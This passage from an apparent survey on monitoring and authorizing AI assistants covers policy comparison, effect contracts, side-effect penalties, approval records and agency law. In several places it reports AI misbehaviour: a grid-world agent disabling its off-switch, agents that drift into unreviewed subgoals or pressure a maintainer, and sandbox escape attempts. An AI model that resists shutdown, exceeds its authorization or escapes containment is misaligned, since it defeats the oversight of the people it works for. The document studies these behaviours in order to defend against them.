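A university's rules on grades illustrate this. Faculty may assign and view both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. Somebody then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave reports eight changes that grant access, four of which involve external grades. Anyone who knows that teaching assistants should have nothing to do with external grades would see the mistake, even if nobody had written that down as a formal requirement. With the corrected policy, the changes involve only teaching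 assistants and internal grades.

The list can also reveal problems that nobody was thinking about. When the university lets relatives of faculty take courses, some of the changes involve people who are themselves faculty. A professor married to another professor could then both assign and receive external grades.

A large policy has too many possible requests to list. Fisler and colleagues tested Margrave on a real program's policy with 50 attribute values, which gives over a quadrillion possible requests if each value can be present or absent. Margrave avoids listing them by storing the policy as a decision diagram, which checks one attribute at a time, skips those that make no difference, and merges branches that continue identically. The diagram still grows exponentially in the worst case, but the comparison in the university example took negligible time on a 2005 computer.

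Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* gives another example, with two versions of a conference's rules for reading papers. The versions give different results when the organizers have assigned a paper to a reviewer who has a conflict of interest. A person comparing the two texts could easily overlook that combination.

Companies now offer similar tools. One from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compares a new set of policies with the old set and classifies it as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable. Another AWS check looks for new access in an updated policy. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) argue that a yes-or-no answer may not be enough, because people may also need to know how much more permissive a policy has become.

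None of this helps with the bookkeeping website, because the policy permits the assistant to submit an invoice both before and after the site's new version. If nobody has edited the policy, old(q) equals new(q) for every request, so the list of changes is empty regardless of what the tools now do. If the firm compares policies for all its agents, the list will include the accounting agent's new right to change salaries, but it won't show that the assistant may be able to influence how the accounting agent uses that right.

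### Tracking what tools do

To detect a change in a tool's behaviour, the firm needs a description of that behaviour to compare. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, propose "effect contracts". An effect contract lists the resources that a call may access, the data it may send, who may receive the data, and what the call may change in other systems. Software can then check these effects against the policy before it allows the call:

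effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the policy allows

When a tool starts forwarding data to another company, its effect contract has to change even though its name and arguments stay the same. The firm can then check whether its original permission still covers the tool. The check can miss a violation if the contract omits an effect, and it may block legitimate work if the contract includes effects the tool can't produce.

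Zhou and Zhang treat writing and updating these contracts as an open problem. A call may have effects that its interface doesn't show, such as an action the service schedules for later. They suggest combining code analysis, which shows what a tool could do, with records of past calls, which show what it did, and the developer's description, which may cover parts that outsiders can't inspect. If a service's code is secret, the firm can try calls in a closed environment, track the data that leaves, and check the state that comes back. Repeating these tests for each version would reveal new recipients of data and new changes to outside systems.

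This is a research direction rather than a tested method, and trial calls, like any test, can miss changes in cases they don't cover. If the bookkeeping website pays only invoices under 500 euros, a trial with a 600-euro invoice would show no difference. The survey also mentions a system in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition. A signature can show that the definition hasn't changed, but not that the service behind it still behaves the same way.

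### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Once the firm knows that something has changed, it may want to know how much. Two measures from research on side effects compare what an agent can achieve from two states. Both were designed to train agents to complete a task without side effects such as breaking a vase. The agent's reward is reduced by a penalty that depends on how far its present state s differs from a baseline state b.

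Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability of one state from another. In the simplest version, ρ(x, y) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. (Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) Relative reachability is the average loss:

d(s, b) = average over all states y of max( ρ(b, y) − ρ(s, y), 0 )

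Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of goals instead of states. Its penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the highest total score on goal i that the agent could then expect. The agent's new reward is its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent should be and the scale is usually the sum of the scores Qᵢ(s, ∅).

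The max in the first formula discards gains, whereas the vertical bars in the second count gains and losses alike. Suppose the firm tracks four outcomes, each with its own goal that scores 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. These might be the assistant's best chances before and after a month of changes:

| Outcome | Before | After | Loss only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order paper | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
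| Cancel a subscription | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pay a supplier | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change a salary | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | 0.35 |

Relative reachability reflects only that subscriptions have become harder to cancel. Without that loss it would be zero, even though the assistant can now pay suppliers and might be able to change salaries. Attainable utility also reflects these gains.

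Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch raises its scores on almost every goal. They tested this in a small grid world where the agent is switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The agent left the switch alone under their full method, but disabled it under relative reachability and under a version of their method that counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues then tried both measures with and without gains, and found the same pattern when they compared the agent with one that had done nothing throughout. Counting gains therefore matters more here than whether the measure is based on states or goals.

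They also note that penalizing gains can discourage an agent from making useful improvements. For an auditor, the equivalent problem is an alarm every time the firm deliberately installs a tool. A firm that only wants to detect growth could reverse the subtraction in relative reachability and average the gains, which gives 0.225 here. It should also look at the individual rows, because one new outcome on a list of 599 moves the average by at most 0.002.

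### What to compare with

Researchers have tried three baselines. The first is the agent's starting state. With this baseline, agents in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. The second is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, an agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

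The third, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It avoided both problems but can miss delayed effects. In the off-switch test, an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so a simple comparison gives a penalty of 1 for disabling it immediately. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the settings Turner and colleagues used. They solve this by having the agent do nothing for several more steps in both cases before comparing.

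A firm monitoring its assistant needs a different baseline from someone training an agent. A training penalty should cover only what the agent itself did, so it works well to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But most of the changes at the start of this section were made by someone else. The new version of the bookkeeping website can pay invoices whether or not the assistant did anything yesterday, so a comparison with inaction would miss that change. The state at the last approved review is therefore a better baseline for monitoring, even though that kind of baseline caused trouble in the sushi restaurant example.

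The firm should also keep that baseline fixed until the next review. If it instead compares each day with the day before and raises an alarm for a rise of 0.05 or more, a daily rise of 0.04 could add up to 0.4 in ten days without triggering it.

Neither measure is practical in its exact form. Relative reachability covers every pair of states, and even a small firm has far too many to compare. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states, and perhaps giving some more weight than others. Attainable utility needs only a list of goals, and five random goals were enough in one of the grid worlds, but someone still has to estimate the best possible score for each goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this by accepting scores from any overseer, including a smaller language model, but such a score may no longer measure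 what the agent can achieve.

### Watching for a jump in influence

The firm can also monitor the assistant's behaviour and estimate how much its actions affect what follows. In the login experiment, the estimated influence was higher when the agent typed a valid password than an invalid one. Unlike the closure, this method could reveal changes that nobody at the firm knows about, such as a leaked password or a website's new behaviour.

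But the alarm can go off only after the assistant has used its new reach. If the password sits unread in the mailbox for a month, the estimate doesn't change. An alarm when the assistant types the password may come soon enough to stop its next actions, but it is too late if a single call can do the damage.

Some changes would not affect the estimate. Krakovna et al. point out that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If the assistant loses the ability to cancel subscriptions and gains the ability to cancel insurance, it may have as many options as before. Averages can also hide rare, influential actions. If one action in 1,000 carries 2 bits of influence and the others carry none, the average is 0.002 bits, so the firm should base the alarm on individual actions, not the average. The estimate will also miss most effects that occur later through colleagues.

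Anything that makes actions more informative without giving the assistant more reach will cause false alarms, such as more detailed error messages or a month with unusually varied work. Even a low false alarm rate is a burden when real changes are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 assistants that each do one run a day, that one run in 10,000 contains a real jump in reach, and that the alarm catches 90% of those jumps but goes off in 1% of ordinary runs. The company would get about ten false alarms a day and about one real alarm every eleven days, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

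A new model is the one change the firm can always anticipate, because the firm or its supplier chooses when to switch. Before the switch, the firm can run the old and new models on the same tests and compare the outcomes. If it waits for a jump to appear in ordinary use, its first evidence of the new model's reach will come from real accounts.

### What to record

Each method needs a record from before the change:

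- For the closure, the firm needs the full list of rules, including those that have no effect yet, and the fact behind each one. Otherwise nobody will know that rule 2 depends on a saved card.
- Policy comparison requires old versions of the policies for every agent, not only the assistant.
- To compare tools, the firm needs their version numbers, effect contracts and the results of trial calls.
- To compare reach, it needs the list of outcomes, the estimated chance of each at the last review, and the model and settings behind those estimates.
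- Behavioural monitoring requires recordings from normal operation, with the state of the firm's accounts as well as the assistant's messages.

Zhou and Zhang add a record of work in progress, which should show which version of a permission authorized each request, how much of any shared limit the agents have used or reserved, and which requests have an unknown outcome. A request can still take effect after the permission behind it is withdrawn. For example, if an order times out and the firm then withdraws the ordering permission, the assistant can't try again, but the first order may still arrive. Request IDs help prevent duplicates, but an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or using another tool, which gives the new request a different ID.

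The firm also needs to record when somebody last checked each fact. The bookkeeping website may start paying invoices without its operator ever announcing the change, and a rule that was correct in March will read the same in November even if it is no longer correct.

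## What a set of outcomes leaves out

Suppose the firm keeps all these records and knows the assistant's reachable set exactly. It still can't tell from the set whether the assistant paid a supplier 500 euros because the office manager asked it to or because a stranger did by email, since both runs leave the same amount in the bank. Several papers from 2026 conclude that a firm should judge how an agent reached an outcome and on whose authority, as well as the outcome.

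### Two runs with the same last call

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests this situation with pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end in the same irreversible call, with the same tool, target and details, but only one has a verifiable chain of steps leading back to an authenticated user who asked for the action. A defence separates the pair if it allows the justified call and blocks the other.

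The pairs belong to five families. In two, the user's request makes clear which run is justified. The other three cover ambiguous requests, cases where one agent has delegated part of its authority to another, and cases where nobody can verify the chain that leads to the call. Keyword filters separated no pairs. A language model given the user's input and the final call separated the pairs in the two families with a clear request, but scored 0% on the other three. With three stronger models as judges, the results for ambiguous requests varied, but those for delegation and unverifiable chains stayed near zero.

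Those zeros are close to inevitable, because even a very capable judge that receives the same text for both runs has to give the same answer, apart from random variation. The more informative result is that the judges mostly erred toward letting the call through when the chain was unverifiable.

The paper's defence, Causal-Chain Authorization, also receives trusted records of where the request came from, how much authority each agent passed on, and what the audit log covers. It separated all five families, with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Adding the missing information was therefore enough to separate them in this benchmark, where the records are assumed to be trustworthy.

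A reviewer that has the records may still misuse them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests for this by keeping the request, the policy and the effect fixed and changing only the evidence of authorization. Each scenario has four versions, which may differ in the scope of a grant, who issued it, or whether somebody has withdrawn it. A reviewer that always approves or always rejects gets half of the versions wrong.

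The order of steps can matter even when every step has been approved. Technometria's *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves records to a new system and must confirm that the backup worked before it deletes the originals. An agent that deletes first reaches the same end state only if the backup happens to have worked.

### Adding the approval to the state

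The obvious reply is that if approval matters, the description of the state should include it. "Paid without approval" is then an outcome like any other, and the firm can ask whether the agent can reach it.

This makes the set larger, but how much larger depends on what the firm wants to know. Take the assistant's twenty orders of exactly 100 euros each:

| What the state records | Possible states |
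|---|---|
| Total spent | 21 |
| Total spent, and whether any order lacked approval | 41 |
| Total spent, and how many orders lacked approval | 231 |
| Whether each order in turn had approval | 2,097,151 |

A firm that wants to rule out unapproved spending needs only the 41 states. Recording whole histories is rarely necessary, because most rules depend on a few facts about the past.

The closure's rules can't refer to the absence of something, so the firm can instead delete the approval, along with every rule that produces one, and run the algorithm again. If the payment still appears, the assistant may be able to pay without approval.

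The need for trust is harder to reduce. An approval recorded in the state is useful only if somebody really gave it. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, proposes signed evidence that a registered approver's key signed one exact action before it ran. This closes a gap, because a fraudster who takes over a mailbox may change a supplier's bank details entirely within a valid session. But the signature proves only that somebody used the key.

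The agent may also have written what the approver read. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes an agent that drafts data-sharing policies. A human reviews each draft, and the publishing system requires an approval that the agent can't produce. The paper states as a proposition that no sequence of the agent's own actions can change the published policies. Under this restriction, the safety question that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied becomes decidable. But the agent's actions can still lead to changes in the published policies, because it writes the text that the human approves.

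The record of an approval can be accurate even if an assistant misled the manager who gave the approval. Causal-Chain Authorization has the same limit, since an intact chain of steps can contain false information.

### Judging every step of a run

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, go further and make the whole run the thing to judge. They call an agent *capable* of a task if at least one possible run reaches the goal. It is *reliably capable* only if it can reach the goal through a run in which every step is admissible:

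∃ run : goal reached ∧ every step admissible

A step is admissible if it passes ten checks, including checks on the user's identity and role, the data and tools involved, the remaining budget, any required human approval, and the audit record. An agent that gives the right answer after reading files it wasn't allowed to read is therefore capable, but it is not reliably capable if it can get the answer only that way.

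We can express this in terms of reachable sets by removing every inadmissible call from A(s) and recomputing the set, which gives a smaller set inside R(H). An outcome in R(H) but outside the smaller set can occur only if the agent breaks a rule, but one inside the smaller set may occur with or without a breach. In that case, the firm can tell which happened only if the state records the approval.

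The "algebra" is a way to combine policies. When two policies apply to a call, the agent may use only the tools that both allow, and it gets the smaller of the two budgets. It needs human approval if either policy requires it, and it must keep any records that either requires. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is the least restrictive one that satisfies both. Delegation works similarly, so an agent can't give another agent more tools or money than it has itself. Combining policies thus reduces what an agent may do, unlike combining tools, which increases what it can cause in Spera's closure.

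They compared their system with a conventional one that checks the user's role and a list of allowed tools. The test had 612 runs with 1,936 steps, and 842 of those steps broke a rule.

| | Role and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking steps stopped or restricted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Permissible steps stopped or restricted | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

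The comparison favours their system, because a step counts as unsafe if it breaks one of the rules that the system was built to check. The 44 steps it missed are more instructive. Tripathi and colleagues trace them to wrong or incomplete information, such as a mislabelled document or an out-of-date description of a service. They express the problem as a bound:

Pr(unsafe step allowed) ≤ Pr(wrong information) + Pr(unsafe step allowed | correct information)

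The algebra can reduce only the last term. Escapes from a closed environment were the hardest case. The system stopped 34 of 43 attempts and missed the rest because its classification of commands was incomplete.

Although they describe security as a property of the path, their system checks only a summary of the past at each step, not the whole run. The summary includes the money left, the approvals given and the chain of agents that passed the task along. This is the same solution as recording approval in the state, but with more facts recorded. The dispute between paths and outcomes is therefore largely about how much to include in the description of a state.

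### Effective authority as what a policy allows

In some recent work, "effective authority" has a different meaning. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses it for what an agent is currently justified in doing. The principal, meaning the person or organization the agent acts for, declares a ceiling. Policy and current evidence then determine how much of the authority under that ceiling the agent has today:

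currently justified authority ≤ declared ceiling

What the agent can technically do is a separate matter. Matt Rice worried on the cap-talk list that "has authority" sounds like "is authorized", and people have since confused the two.

Shajari wants this concept because organizations have never relied on access rights alone to control their staff. An employee who is able and formally allowed to do something may still refrain, out of professional judgment or fear of losing the job. Fear of losing a job doesn't restrain software, so the firm needs another way to adjust the software's freedom to suit the circumstances.

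Shajari's main example is an agent that trades on a financial market. Its developers tested it in calm conditions, but the market has since been severely disrupted. The test results are still valid, but they don't apply to the disrupted market. The system can lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or let it only make recommendations, even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and its limit falls in version 42 before the order goes out, the gateway rejects the order. Shajari tested a prototype only for trading, with a simulated broker.

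Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, add that a permission can lapse even if the agent stays under the ceiling on its authority. When users grant authority, they also fix which later changes to the agent will leave the grant in force. If the agent switches to a model from an unapproved provider, the grant is suspended, even if the agent's next call would be harmless. An agent can earn more authority below the ceiling by performing well, but it cannot raise the ceiling.

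Authority in the policy sense and in the causal sense can move independently:

| Event | What the policy allows | What the assistant can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The firm suspends the ordering tool but forgets the shop's website | less | nearly the same |
| The bookkeeping website starts paying invoices | the same | more |
| The manager raises the order limit to 1,000 euros, with 50 euros in the bank | more | the same |

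The policy sense is what a gateway needs in order to decide whether the next call may run. Whoever sets the ceiling needs the causal sense, because a ceiling is only sensible if its author knows what the permitted calls could lead to. Zhang and Zhang's security theorem connects the two. It guarantees that no protected effect exceeds the user's ceiling, but only if

actual effects of a call ⊆ effects the monitor has on record for it

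The new version of the bookkeeping website breaks this condition, and the guarantee fails with it.

### Actual and apparent authority in law

Lawyers have long used a similar pair of concepts for human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, defines both. An agent has *actual authority* to take an action if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take that action. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. An agent with only apparent authority can still bind its principal to a contract that the principal never permitted.

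Actual authority is broader than the written instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares it to a specification in computer science, except that the law fills the gaps. Someone told to use an overnight delivery service, but not which one, has implied authority to choose. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that implied authority might also arise when a user repeatedly lets an AI agent do a kind of task without intervening. If the office manager ignores the assistant's 300-euro orders for months, the assistant's actual authority may have grown even though no one changed its settings.

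Apparent authority is closer to what an agent can cause. Suppose the firm tells a furniture supplier that the assistant handles its purchasing, and separately forbids the assistant to spend more than 100 euros. The assistant then orders a chair for 500 euros. If a court applied the rules for human agents, the firm would probably owe the money, because the supplier had no reason to suspect a limit. As with Bob and the account file, the effect depends on how somebody else responds, and here also on what the supplier reasonably believes. An auditor who wants to include contracts in the reachable set has to record what the firm has told outsiders.

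Revoking apparent authority is also harder than changing a setting. Under the Restatement, an agent's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority. It ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority, so the firm would have to tell the supplier.

How far these rules cover AI is unsettled, since the Restatement defines an agent as a person. The British law firm Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* treats an AI system as an instrument of its user, and the user as bound by the terms the system accepts. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. It discusses a case that an airline lost after its chatbot misled a passenger, because the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for its website.

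Both views put the deployer at risk, but the deployer's defences may differ. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. If the assistant is merely an instrument, the firm may be unable to argue that the assistant exceeded its authority. A human agent who exceeds their authority can also be personally liable, but the assistant has no money of its own, so the loss has to fall on the firm, the supplier or the developer.

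### New subgoals with the same tools

An agent makes up new subgoals during a long task. These change which outcomes the agent pursues, but they don't enlarge the set it could reach by any strategy, because its tools and surroundings stay the same. The person who approved the original task never saw the new subgoals. In the AISI tests, for instance, one agent whose task was to find a piece of data ended up pressuring a software maintainer.

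Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, require authorization for a new subgoal before the agent may act on it. The user first approves a structured task description, which lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources, and the conditions for finishing. When the agent adds, replaces or delegates a subgoal, a separate program checks that everything the subgoal could lead to still fits the description. It checks each external action again just before the action takes effect, and neither check relies on the agent's own explanation of its subgoal.

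The smallest example is a failed software deployment. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the program and may direct public traffic to the selected version, but it must record a review between the two steps. In the bad run, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds", which leaves out the review. A list of permitted actions allows both steps, but the checker rejects the new goal, so the agent never directs traffic to the unreviewed version.

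Zhu and Wang built 48 such situations, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable version that share the same task, tools and starting state. They compared six controls, all of which completed the 48 acceptable cases. On the unacceptable ones, the results were:

| Control | Cases that entered a forbidden state | Other unacceptable cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 33 | 11 |
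| List of actions and resources for each goal | 33 | 6 |
| Check of each step's stated purpose | 33 | 6 |
| Check of the final state | 33, detected afterwards | 11 |
| Check of past and planned actions | 0 | 11 |
| Full check of subgoals and actions | 0 | 0 |

Checking the final state caught all 33 violations, but only after they had happened. Looking ahead prevented them, which is the purpose of a reachability calculation. The 11 cases that got past the look-ahead involved no forbidden state. In five, the agent expanded the resources it used; in five, it relied on an out-of-date authorization; and in one, it combined subgoals without the required evidence. A firm could also include these facts in the state, if someone anticipated them.

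The zeros in the last row show that the program enforces its own rules in cases that Zhu and Wang wrote for it. No language model chose the subgoals, so the study doesn't show how often real agents drift. The checker also scales poorly, because it goes through every possible order of the steps in parallel subgoals and accepts at most 256 sequences. Two subgoals with five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, which is just under the limit. Three can interleave in 756,756 ways, so the checker does not reach a decision.

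Somebody also has to turn the user's wishes into the structured description, and people can disagree about what a request covers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gave automated judges full records of what agents had done. In a sample that a human also judged, the human and the automated judges agreed every time on whether the agent had finished the task, but 97% of the time on whether it had exceeded its authority. In one disagreement, the automated judge treated background information as permission, while the human read the request more narrowly. A complete record of the run couldn't settle that disagreement because the request itself was ambiguous.

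### The worst case, the likely case and who is answerable

The reachable set is the right way to find the worst outcome that an agent's tools allow, whatever subgoals the agent invents and whoever writes to its mailbox. But a firm that finds a loss of 5,000 euros in the set still doesn't know how likely that loss is. That depends on how the model behaves, and two assistants can have the same set, with or without a probability threshold, even if one tries to overspend in one run in ten and the other in one run in a million.

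The set of outcomes also doesn't determine who should pay. The same 5,000-euro loss might fall on the firm if it told the supplier that the assistant could sign, or on the supplier if the firm had warned them that it couldn't. A court would want to know who approved what, what they had read beforehand, and what the firm had led the supplier to believe.
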